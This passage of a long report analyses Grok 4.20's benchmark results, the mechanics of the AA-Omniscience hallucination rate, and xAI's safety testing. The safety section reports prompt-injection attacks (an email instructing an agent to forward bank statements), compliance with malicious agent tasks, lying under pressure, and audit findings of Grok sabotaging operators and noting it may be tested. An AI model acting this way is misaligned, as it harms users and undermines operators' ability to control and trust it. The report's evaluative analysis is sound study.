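| 4.1 | June | – | 38 | 54 | – | – |
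| 4.1.1 | August | – | 38 | 56 | 61 | – |
| 5.0 | October | – | – | – | 31 | 35 |

Grok 4.3's Intelligence Index score fell from 53 to 38 in June, although the model had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) therefore puts Grok 4.5 16 points above Grok 4.3, rather than the one point found by comparing it with the old score. Musk had disclosed that Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters (weights), three times as many as its predecessor.

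Grok 4.3's score fell so much partly because Artificial Analysis removed two of the tests on which it did best. It had scored 98 percent on the telecom test and 81 percent on IFBench, which together probably contributed about 13 of its 53 points. Artificial Analysis replaced the telecom test with a harder customer-support test set in a bank, on which the top model in July, Grok 4.5, scored only 33 percent. The bank test had a weight of 14 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so it can't have added more than 4.6 points to Grok 4.3's score. Grok 4.20 had also done well on the two removed tests and would probably have scored below 38 on version 4.1.

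Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, behind only Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) said Musk's company had until then been "long stuck in AI's second tier", which fits Grok 4.20's score in March.

### Where Grok and the leaders stand now

Version 5 of the index, from October 27, reversed much of that comeback. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 at its launch, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), while Grok 4.6 now has 31. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* listed Grok 4.7 at 35 in late November, about level with Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36 in October.

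Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the index with 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, about three points behind, and Gemini 4 Carbon trails it with 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Grok 4.7 is 30 points behind the leader. In points, that is more than three times xAI's gap in March, but the two gaps aren't directly comparable because a point on version 5 of the index is not the same size as a point on version 4.0.

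Grok 4.6 scored 88.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, level with the best models, but that test was too easy to separate it from Claude Fable 5.1. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, Grok 4.6 scored 20.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.9 percent, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

Another possible cause is that companies prepare their models for tests they can see. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of the index that depends on hidden questions or answers from 20 to 40 percent, partly to prevent this, and version 5 raised it to 60 percent. Grok 4.6's fall does not prove that xAI prepared its model this way, because the new tests are also harder.

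Grok has also lost the cost advantage that Grok 4.20 had. Grok 4.7 at its highest setting costs $7.77 per index task, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 per task in October and scored 55.

Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.20 no score on version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The environmental group Globaia stopped using the index for its chart of AI progress because version 5 covered only the newest models. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index in October for comparisons over time. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both tests. It would make sense to compare Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.7 on this scale.

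### Votes on Arena

Arena instead rates models by users' votes. A user asks a question, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. A model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which opponents. Grok 4.20 Beta1, an early version, was fourth in the April 8 list that MUFG reproduced, a better result than one would expect from its index score.

Both results can be right. People on Arena mostly ask things they would ask any chatbot, and they may prefer an answer for its tone or clarity, or choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one. Half of the Intelligence Index came from coding and agent tasks, which a voter reading two short replies has little chance to judge.

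Small differences in rank mean little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models was shrinking, and when ratings are close, a few points can move a model several places. By the standard Elo formula, a model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4 percent of comparisons. It takes about 5,000 direct comparisons to distinguish that from an even match with reasonable confidence.

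Arena also ranks models that search the web before answering, but reports of Grok 4.20's position conflict. Aigazine's *Grok 4.20 Posts 22% Hallucination Rate* puts it first, while Aigazine elsewhere placed the multi-agent version seventh. The two reports may describe different dates or variants. First place would fit a model that xAI built around live access to the web and X, but that is weak evidence that it ranked first.

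### The trading contest

The Alpha Arena trading contest has one advantage over most tests because nobody can memorize market prices in advance. Grok 4.20 gained 12 percent there over two weeks, but that could easily have been luck.

Imagine a trader with no skill whose account typically rises or falls by 3 percent a day. Over ten trading days the typical swing is

3% × √10 ≈ 9.5%,

so a gain of 12 percent or more happens about one time in ten. If ten such traders enter and trade independently, the chance that at least one of them gains that much is about two in three. Someone will usually look talented, and the audience will hear about that one.

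Showing real skill takes far longer. A model with a true advantage of 0.2 percent a day, enormous by the standards of professional investors, would need about 900 trading days before the gain stood out clearly from daily swings of 3 percent. That is more than three years, and xAI released four newer models within eight months of opening the Grok 4.20 beta. Even then, the result would be better evidence of skill at trading than at the research, writing and coding that xAI sold the model for.

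### No index score for the four agents

Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.20 only as a single agent. Its page for the model covers the reasoning and non-reasoning variants, and its late-November list of 15 xAI models includes no multi-agent version. Any site that shows an Intelligence Index score for the multi-agent version must have copied it from one of the single-agent variants.

The multi-agent version would also be hard to test in the same way. It can't call functions in a developer's own program, and a tester needs a connection like that to let a model look up a simulated customer's account or change its settings. Artificial Analysis could have run the question-and-answer tests, such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but an index score requires all ten tests.

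Aigazine's seventh place for search is therefore the only known ranking of the multi-agent version.

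## What the record-low hallucination rate measures

Grok 4.20 beat every other model on one measure, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall. Its rate was 22 percent in March 2026 and 17 percent after the April revision, both record lows. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to get right, and measures how often it answers them wrongly instead of declining. The share of Grok's answers that were false was higher, at about a third. Grok 4.20 kept its hallucination rate low by declining often, leaving about 60 of every 100 questions unanswered or only partly answered.

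### How the test works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

An automated program gave OpenAI's GPT-5 official documentation and other authoritative sources, and GPT-5 used them to write questions with short, exact answers such as a name, a date or a number. The program then revised or discarded the weak questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the program added that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020. It discarded a question about the day on which the documentation for Python 3.13 last changed, because the answer depends on knowing one particular web page. Artificial Analysis wanted questions that only an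 expert in the field could answer, so it also tried them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

The model must answer from memory, without web search or other tools. Its instructions are to give only the answer, and to make clear if it doesn't know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer.

A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, then gives each reply one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it can't be certain without checking a table, the reply counts as not attempted.

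GPT-5's role could favor OpenAI's models, since the wording may suit them, but that would not have helped Grok. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the scores may not carry over to other languages.

### What the two scores count

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate leaves the correct answers out:

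hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined)

The net score, which Artificial Analysis treats as the main result, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / (correct + partial + wrong + declined)

It runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns, and a declined question counts as zero.

The accuracy and hallucination rate of Grok 4.20's April revision can be calculated from two later reports. One found that Grok 4.3 was 8 points more accurate than the revision but had a hallucination rate 8 points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The other report gave Grok 4.3's accuracy as 35 percent and its hallucination rate as 25 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The revision must therefore have had an accuracy of about 27 percent and a hallucination rate of about 17 percent.

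Out of 100 questions, then, Grok 4.20 got 27 right and failed to get 73 right. Of those 73, it answered

0.17 × 73 ≈ 12

wrongly, and it declined or only partly answered the other 61. Its net score was 27 − 12 = 15. Leaving out the partial answers, it gave 39 answers in all, and 12 of them, or 31 percent, were wrong.

That error rate applies to questions written for experts. Jackson and colleagues warn against generalizing their comparisons to question sets of a different difficulty. People who ask Grok everyday questions should get wrong answers much less often.

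### The record and the rivals

Artificial Analysis announced the March result in a post on X, which is quoted by Kuzevska, co-founder of a company that builds AI sales systems. When Grok could not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 22 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the previous record holder, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The Decoder reports the same result as a 78 percent "non-hallucination rate."

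xAI had come close to the record before. On March 4, shortly before Grok 4.20 reached developers, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard had the older Grok 3 mini at 25.4 percent, just behind Claude Haiku 4.5's 24.7 percent. The highlights at the top of that leaderboard listed two still older Claude models at 0 percent, which would have made Grok's 22 percent no record at all. But neither model appears in the detailed results, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test, had put one of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, at 48 percent. The zeros were almost certainly a display error.

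By April 24, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard showed the revised Grok 4.20 first with a hallucination rate of 17 percent, the March snapshot second at 22 percent and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro third at 25 percent. The fall from 22 to 17 percent was a real change, because each rate is probably calculated from more than 4,000 questions, and with that many, chance would rarely move a rate by even two points.

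The reasoning variant set both records. The non-reasoning variant was not in the top three, so its rate was probably 25 percent or higher.

The table shows what each model did with 100 questions. The figures for the other models come from the March 4 leaderboard. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of all right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of answers wrong |
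|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, April revision | 27 | 12 | 61 | 17% | 15 | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, non-reasoning | 14 | 21 | 65 | 25% | −8 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 33 | 21 | 61% | 14 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 41 | 38 | 21 | 64% | 4 | 48% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 25 | 54 | 21 | 72% | −29 | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 45 | 11 | 80% | −1 | 51% |

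Claude Haiku 4.5, which held the record before Grok, gave more wrong answers than right ones. It ranked first only because it declined or partly answered 65 questions out of 100. Grok 4.20 declined almost as often but got nearly twice as many right, so its record was a better achievement than Haiku's.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate almost three times Grok's, yet it gave twice as many right answers and a smaller share of its answers was wrong. Its rate looks bad because it counts only the questions Gemini didn't get right. There were just 45 of those, and Gemini gave a wrong answer to half of them.

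Grok 4.20 also gave 14 fewer right answers than the much older Grok 4 (27 compared with 41), but it gave 25 fewer wrong ones. If Grok 4 had withheld 40 of its answers at random, it would have lost about 21 right ones and 19 wrong ones. Grok 4.20 therefore did better than random withholding would have, although part of the difference may come from changes in the model's knowledge.

### Why the rate rose again in later models

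Grok's hallucination rate tripled within three months of the April revision, while its net score went up.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, April revision | 27 | 12 | 61 | 17% | 15 | 31% |
| Grok 4.3, April 30 | 35 | 16 | 49 | 25% | 18 | 32% |
| Grok 4.5, July 8 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 54% | 26 | 33% |

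(The net scores for Grok 4.3 and 4.5 are Artificial Analysis's own. The rounded figures for Grok 4.3 would give 19.)

About two thirds of the answers from both Grok 4.20 and the newer Grok 4.5 were right. But Grok 4.5 answered twice as many questions, so the hallucination rate alone makes it look much less reliable than Grok 4.20.

The rate also rises because a model that knows more fails on fewer questions, so each wrong answer adds more to the rate. The questions it still fails on also tend to be the hardest. Grok 4.5 failed on 48 questions out of 100 and Grok 4.20 on 73, so each wrong answer added about 2 points to Grok 4.5's rate and about 1.4 to Grok 4.20's. If Grok 4.5 had given only 12 wrong answers, as Grok 4.20 did, its rate would still have been 26 percent.

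Most of the rise is real, though. When Grok 4.5 did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this a common pattern: larger models have more knowledge but are also more confident in it.

### Who is better off with a model that declines

A model that declines is most useful when someone or something else can take over. Suppose a company sends 100 such questions to a model, and an employee looks up each one that the model declines or only partly answers. If the employee always finds the right answer, the company ends up with these results:

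| Model | Right in the end | Wrong | Look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 88 | 12 | 61 |
| Grok 4.5 | 74 | 26 | 22 |

With Grok 4.20, the employee does 39 more look-ups and the company avoids 14 errors, or about three extra look-ups for each error avoided. That is worthwhile for a law firm checking citations before a filing, but not for someone preparing a pub quiz.

The case for Grok 4.20 is much weaker when the user has no way to follow up on a declined question. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Grok 4.5 has the higher net score, 26 to 15. Grok 4.20 comes out ahead only in a narrow range, when a wrong answer does between 1.9 and about 2.2 times as much harm as a right one does good. Above that range, its 12 wrong answers outweigh its 27 right ones, and the user would do better to ask neither model.

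Jackson and colleagues also suggest that models with little knowledge that reliably decline questions they can't answer may suit systems with tools, because a model should run a search when it detects that it lacks an answer.

### How a very small model reached 1 percent

By September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had set a new record for the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1 percent. Its name indicates about one billion parameters, compared with 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.5. G9v3-3B, also very small judging by its name, was second at 12 percent. None of the three models with the lowest rates ranked in the top three for accuracy or net score.

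A model can reach 1 percent while knowing next to nothing. If it answers only three questions out of 100 and gets two right and one wrong, its rate is

1 / (100 − 2) ≈ 1%.

Its accuracy is 2 percent and its net score is 1. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have an even lower hallucination rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first published results. They regard this as a minor problem, because the model that declined most in those results still attempted 42 percent of the questions. They suggest halving the penalty for a wrong answer, which would help models that attempt to answer.

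A model can also get a low hallucination rate without good judgment, because the grader records an empty reply as not attempted. On the March 4 leaderboard, the small Gemma 3 270M had the fifth-lowest rate, 32 percent, ahead of every leading model. Out of every 100 questions, it answered fewer than one correctly and 32 wrongly. A model with so little knowledge seems unlikely to have been good at detecting which questions it couldn't answer. It may often have failed to produce an answer at all.

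Most very small models have high hallucination rates. Gemma 3 4B, a larger model from the same family, had the highest rate on that leaderboard, at 99 percent. Whatever its size, a model gets a low rate only by declining or failing to answer.

The Intelligence Index now scores accuracy and avoiding hallucinations separately. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists accuracy as 10 percent of the index and avoiding hallucinations as 5 percent. A model that declined every question would get all 5 points for avoiding hallucinations but none for accuracy.

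### Memory without search

AA-Omniscience does not test Grok with web search, which most of its users can let it use. Artificial Analysis argues that a model's stored knowledge still matters, because the model needs it to choose what to search for. It gives the example of a question about "MCP" that clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol. A model that interprets the letters as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

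Search can also introduce errors. A model may misread a page, mix up two events or rely on an article that is wrong. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate measures how often a model fails to recognize a gap in its memory, so a low rate is weak evidence that these search errors are rare.

In March, Kuzevska asked Grok 4.20 Heavy and three rival models 22 questions, including four meant to prompt made-up answers. Grok handled three of the four well, declining in one case to invent a 2024 revenue figure for Kuzevska's own private company. The fourth question was how many Chinese military aircraft had flown near Taiwan on March 7. Grok's answer was two, with news citations. According to the CNN report that Kuzevska used as the answer key, the two aircraft had flown on March 6 and there was no reported activity on March 7. Grok had given the correct date when Kuzevska asked about the wider period.

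All four models gave the same answer, so they may have relied on a news report that dated the flights differently. Grok passed three of the four questions, the same as ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4.6, even though Claude's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 61 percent. Four questions are too few to rank the models, but they show that a model with a record-low hallucination rate can still give a doubtful date and cite a source for it.

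The multi-agent version is another gap. Since Artificial Analysis tested only single agents, the record can't be credited to agents checking one another's work.

### Why Grok 4.20 declined more

The causes can only be inferred from the scores. The most likely cause is training that rewarded the model for declining to answer when it was unsure.

Grok 4.1 Fast had an accuracy of 25 percent, close to Grok 4.20's 27 percent, but it gave 54 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12 for Grok 4.20. This suggests that nearly all the improvement came from declining questions that the older model would have answered wrongly. Google made a similar change at about the same time. Accuracy stayed at about 55 percent from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while the hallucination rate fell from 91 to 50 percent.

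It is easy to see how training could do this. Suppose a model is 20 percent sure of an answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one costs nothing, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns zero, so training favors the guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, guessing earns

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

points on average, and training favors declining. With that penalty, answering pays only when the model is more than 50 percent sure. Jackson and colleagues, citing earlier research, blame persistent hallucination partly on tests that use the first kind of scoring.

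xAI may also have prepared for this test in particular. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the questions in November 2025 to help companies build more reliable models, along with the exact instructions it gives to each model. There is no evidence that xAI trained on either. It would also be hard to detect, because a model that had learned to decline in this format would do so on the unpublished questions as well.

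Better instruction-following probably helped too. The test includes an instruction to admit not knowing an answer, and a model that follows instructions better should do that more often. In March, Grok 4.20 had the top score on the instruction-following test IFBench, 82.9 percent, 29 points above Grok 4. But instruction-following can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4.3 had the same IFBench score as the April revision, 81 percent, and a hallucination rate 8 points higher.

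A smaller size could explain why Grok 4.20 had less factual knowledge than Grok 4. Musk has put Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters, and his figures for Grok 4.5 imply about 500 billion for its predecessor. xAI has not disclosed Grok 4.20's size, but if it was closer to the smaller figure, the model had less room to store facts. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less.

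### "Lowest hallucination rate on the market"

xAI turned the result into a slogan. By the end of March it was advertising Grok 4.20 to developers as having "the lowest hallucination rate on the market", according to *The Next Frontier of Enterprise AI*, an unofficial copy of its API page. OpenRouter used the same phrase in its catalog and added that the model gave "consistently precise and truthful responses".

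The slogan was accurate when xAI introduced it, if "hallucination rate" means the rate on AA-Omniscience and "the market" means the models that Artificial Analysis had tested. It was still accurate on April 30, when the revised Grok 4.20 kept its lead over the new Grok 4.3. By September it was false, because three models had lower rates on the same test.

OpenRouter still used the phrase after xAI's price cut and the release of Grok 4.3. The same entry still called Grok 4.20 xAI's "newest flagship model", so nobody seems to have updated the text. Google Cloud's wording, "extremely low hallucination rates", is safer because it doesn't depend on what other companies release.

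Even in April, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a smaller share of wrong answers than Grok, though a customer could easily take the slogan to mean that Grok's answers were the least likely to be false. OpenRouter's description of the model as "consistently" truthful is even harder to defend, because the model got almost a third of its answers wrong on this test. The slogan also omits the name of the test, which matters because companies measure hallucination in different ways. For example, the 4.2 percent that xAI reported for Grok 4.1 counted errors in replies written with web search.

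Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected some others, added new ones and switched to a different grading model. Most models score lower on the new version. The firm warns that the results aren't directly comparable with the old ones, so Grok 4.20's 17 percent can't be ranked against current scores.

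In early December, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates on the new version, at 4 percent each, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, was third at 8 percent.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79 percent. It therefore gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, as many as Grok 4.20 had given on the old set, and its hallucination rate was

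12 / 21 ≈ 57%,

more than three times Grok 4.20's record. It also gave 79 right answers, compared with Grok's 27.

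## What xAI's safety tests found

In chat, Grok 4.20 refused almost every harmful request that xAI tried, but it was much easier to misuse as an agent. It complied with 30 percent of the malicious tasks in one test, and hidden instructions hijacked it in 33 percent of the attacks in another. It lied less under pressure than Grok 4 had. Nearly all the public evidence comes from xAI's system card, published on April 7, 2026, 49 days after the public beta opened.

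### Seven weeks without a safety report

xAI may have run the tests even though the report was missing. It wrote in the system card that it checked the model's safety throughout training. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the policy in force at launch, says that the company reviews test scores and safeguards before it releases a model. But the framework hardly commits xAI to publishing anything. It lists test results among the things xAI "may publish", and it has no separate rule for betas.

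California has a stricter AI safety law, SB 53. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new "frontier model", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which reproduces the law's main provision. A system card can serve as the report. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and follow their own published frameworks.

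Whether xAI broke this rule depends partly on what counts as deploying a model. The law exempts access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" a model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). xAI could argue that the beta was such an evaluation, since subscribers had to select the model themselves and the company promised to improve it weekly. That argument is weak because subscribers paid $30 a month to get answers. It is weaker still after March 10, because developers could then build the model into their own products, and Oracle was selling it to business customers two weeks before the card came out.

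The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used to train any earlier model they build on. xAI has not published the total for Grok 4.20.

The card suggests that xAI thought the law applied. It has short entries on languages, output formats, intended uses and restrictions, in the same order as the statute. The Grok 4.1 card, from before the law took effect, has no such entries. The statute also requires the model's release date, but the only date in the Grok 4.20 card is on its title page. xAI may have regarded April 7 as the release and everything before it as testing.

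California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI Safety Act*. There is no known case of this kind over Grok 4.20, and the model card's late release seems to have drawn little public criticism.

Grok 4's launch without a safety report had drawn much more criticism. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quoted Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its risk assessments. Grok 4's model card is dated 42 days after its release, so by these dates users of Grok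 4.20 waited a week longer for a model card.

### How xAI trained the model to behave

xAI wanted Grok 4.20 to refuse requests that clearly intend to break the law, but to answer ones that are only sensitive or controversial. A question about how a poison affects the body, for example, is far more likely to come from a student than from a poisoner.

xAI first trained the model on examples in which it reasons about the refusal policy before replying. It then used reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests. The harmless ones are necessary because a model rewarded only for refusing would learn to refuse everything. xAI also used the model to generate attacks on its own safeguards, and trained it to resist them.

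To reduce lying, flattery and similar tendencies, xAI used a language model to rate how serious Grok's bad behavior was during training, and lowered Grok's reward accordingly. Suppose a convincing answer earns 1 point, an honest "I don't know" earns 0.4, and the penalty for an invented source is 0.7. A convincing answer with an invented source then earns only 0.3, so training favors honesty. But if the rating model misses the invented source, the dishonest answer keeps its full point, and Grok may learn to hide its inventions better.

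xAI had relied mainly on instructions in Grok 4's system prompt to prevent lying and political bias, according to its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Those instructions make it hard to compare Grok 4 with Grok 4.20 on the next two tests.

### Malicious tasks and hidden instructions

AgentHarm is a public test in which a user openly asks an agent with tools to carry out a malicious task of several steps, such as fraud or harassment. xAI ran it without jailbreaks and reported a violation rate of 30 percent. xAI does not explain in the card whether a violation means finishing the task or only starting it.

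This is much worse than in chat, where the rate for plain harmful requests rounded to zero. One possible reason is that a harmful project breaks down into steps that look innocent, such as finding an address or drafting an email. xAI may also have had fewer examples of agents' work to train on.

AgentDojo tests how well an agent resists prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads while doing an ordinary task for an honest user. For instance, a user might ask for a summary of the day's email, and one message might tell the agent to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. Attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded 33 percent of the time.

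A rate like that adds up quickly. If an agent reads five booby-trapped pages and each has an independent 33 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.67⁵ ≈ 86%.

At Grok 4's rate of 2 percent, it would be about 10 percent. Most pages contain no attack, but an agent that searches the open web may read pages written by anyone.

xAI's table for these two tests has no column for earlier models, although its other tables do. The missing figures are in the older cards, and on both tests Grok 4.20 did much worse than its predecessors.

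| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning | Grok 4.20, single-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, violations | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 2% | 5% | 33% |
| MASK, lies under pressure | 43% | 49% | 27% |

The model may not have worsened as much as the first two rows imply. xAI tested Grok 4 with a system prompt that contained safety instructions, and Grok 4.1 with the finished product's system prompt. The Grok 4.20 card does not describe the system prompt for these tests. If xAI left out the safety instructions, that could explain some or all of the increase. But in that case, a developer whose system prompt also lacked them would get a model about as easy to hijack as the one xAI tested.

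xAI's comments on the results do not mention any increase. It wrote that Grok 4.20 "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm and that safety training had greatly improved resistance to attacks. Both remarks appear almost word for word in the Grok 4.1 card, where xAI was describing rates of 14 and 5 percent.

### Lying under pressure

MASK measures lying separately from ignorance. The tester puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie. The model might play the spokesman for a toy company while a journalist asks whether the company has ever recalled a product. In a separate conversation, the tester asks the same question neutrally to find out what the model believes. The first answer counts as a lie if the model holds a consistent belief and the answer contradicts it.

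Grok 4.20 lied on 27 percent of the questions, down from 43 percent for Grok 4. If the model has no consistent belief about a question, its answer can't count as a lie, but the question stays in the total. If 20 of every 100 questions were like this, Grok 4.20 would have lied on 27 of the other 80, or 34 percent.

The original MASK test has 1,000 questions, enough to rule out chance as the cause of a 16-point drop. But a change in the test may have contributed, because xAI used a "modified version" for Grok 4.20 and didn't describe the modification. xAI gives the same 43 percent score for Grok 4 as in the August 2025 card, so it may have compared Grok 4.20's score on the modified test with Grok 4's old score on the original.

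xAI's own tentative explanation is that Grok 4.20 follows instructions better. That makes sense if the instruction is to be honest, and under its framework xAI does tell its models in the system prompt not to deceive users. But MASK uses system prompts of its own, and some of them may push the model toward lying. Following those more faithfully would raise the score.

xAI's criterion for releasing a model is that it lies on fewer than half of the MASK questions. Grok 4.20 met this easily, but Grok 4.1 with reasoning had only just passed.

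xAI has not always kept to the limit. It first adopted it in August 2025, and a week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied on 71.9 percent of the questions, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's defense was that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, as quoted in the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the breach just after California's governor had signed SB 53, which requires the largest companies to follow their own safety policies.

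AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that also published the blog post, objected to the limit itself because MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model could pass by telling journalists the truth about toy recalls and still be dangerous if it pursued its own aims while running a company's computers. A limit of one lie in every two answers is also very loose for a product xAI calls "truth-seeking".

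### The automated audit

In its broadest test, xAI used a program to try to draw bad behavior out of Grok. People wrote short starting scenarios, and the program, which builds on Anthropic's auditing tool Petri 2.0, developed them into detailed situations that put pressure on the model. xAI then reported how often each kind of behavior appeared. This method can cover many more situations than people could write by hand, but the results depend on how realistic the situations are.

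Suppose a company that runs a dam sets Grok up to work for it and writes its system prompt, which makes the company Grok's operator. The program might give Grok an email account, control of the floodgates and a folder of messages, one of which reveals that the operator plans to flood a village. If Grok locks the gates or alerts a newspaper without being asked, the audit counts this as sabotage. xAI mentions the flooding of a village as a case that provoked such action, but the other details here are invented.

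| Behavior in the audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20, single-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with misuse, in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Helps with misuse, as an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Same, when the system prompt encourages it | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Validates a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Sabotages the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Sabotages xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Remarks that it may be in a test | 10% | 8% | 9% |

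Grok 4.20 engaged in sabotage and went along with users' delusions less often than the older models. If a user insists that passing cars are flashing coded messages, for example, it is more likely to disagree. xAI links this to its training against sycophancy.

Whether less sabotage is always better is debatable. Many people would want someone to stop a village from being flooded. But the message could be forged or Grok could misread it, and then it would have disabled a dam for no reason. An AI that acts against its operator whenever it thinks this is justified is also hard to control. xAI evidently gives these dangers more weight, since it classifies sabotage under the risk of losing control of a model.

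xAI doesn't say how many scenarios it ran. With 100 per model, the fall in validated delusions from 4 to 2 percent would mean little, and a fall like the one in sabotage of users since Grok 4 would happen by chance about one time in ten. The doubling of misuse under an encouraging system prompt, from 16 to 32 percent, would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred.

In about one in eleven audits, Grok wrote that it might be in a test. A model may behave better when it identifies a possible test, so the true rates of bad behavior could be higher than those measured. xAI acknowledges that Grok may also have recognized some tests without writing that it had.

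xAI also asked Grok open-ended questions about itself. Asked what it would do if it had no duties or constraints, it expressed a wish to modify itself, become more intelligent, spread and explore the universe. That is weak evidence of actual aims, because the texts a model learns from include a great deal of science fiction, and exploring the universe is close to xAI's own stated mission. Grok consistently denied being conscious.

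### Why obedience cuts both ways

xAI attributes the rise in misuse to better instruction following, and the audit supports this. An encouraging system prompt made no difference to Grok 4, which helped with misuse 16 percent of the time either way, and Grok 4.1's rate even fell by 4 points. Grok 4.20's rate rose by 14 points. The older models seem to have largely disregarded the encouragement, while Grok 4.20 often acted on it.

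Companies that build on a model want it to follow their instructions even when a user argues. A bank, for example, may tell Grok never to discuss one customer's account with another. Microsoft also relies on Grok 4.20 following instructions when it requires its customers to add safety instructions to the system prompt. But a scammer can write a system prompt too, and a model that follows the bank's instructions more reliably may also follow the scammer's.

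The usual remedy is to rank instructions by who gave them, with the AI company's safety rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Text that an agent reads on a web page has no authority. xAI says in its framework that it trains its models to respect such a hierarchy. On this evidence, the training had limited success, since operators often got Grok 4.20 to break the safety rules and a third of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded using text that should have had no authority.

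In the chat refusal tests, by contrast, jailbreaks placed in the system prompt almost never worked. Those tests used fixed templates and a single message. The audit builds a situation around the request, giving Grok a role and apparent reasons to help, which is probably closer to what a determined person would do.

The risk is greatest in the API, where developers write their own system prompts. In the Grok app, xAI writes the main instructions itself.

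### Biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion

xAI also tested how much Grok 4.20 could help someone do serious harm. It ran these tests with the safeguards off, to measure the model's ability and leave its willingness aside. Much of this knowledge is "dual-use": the biology that helps a laboratory make vaccines could also help someone make a weapon.

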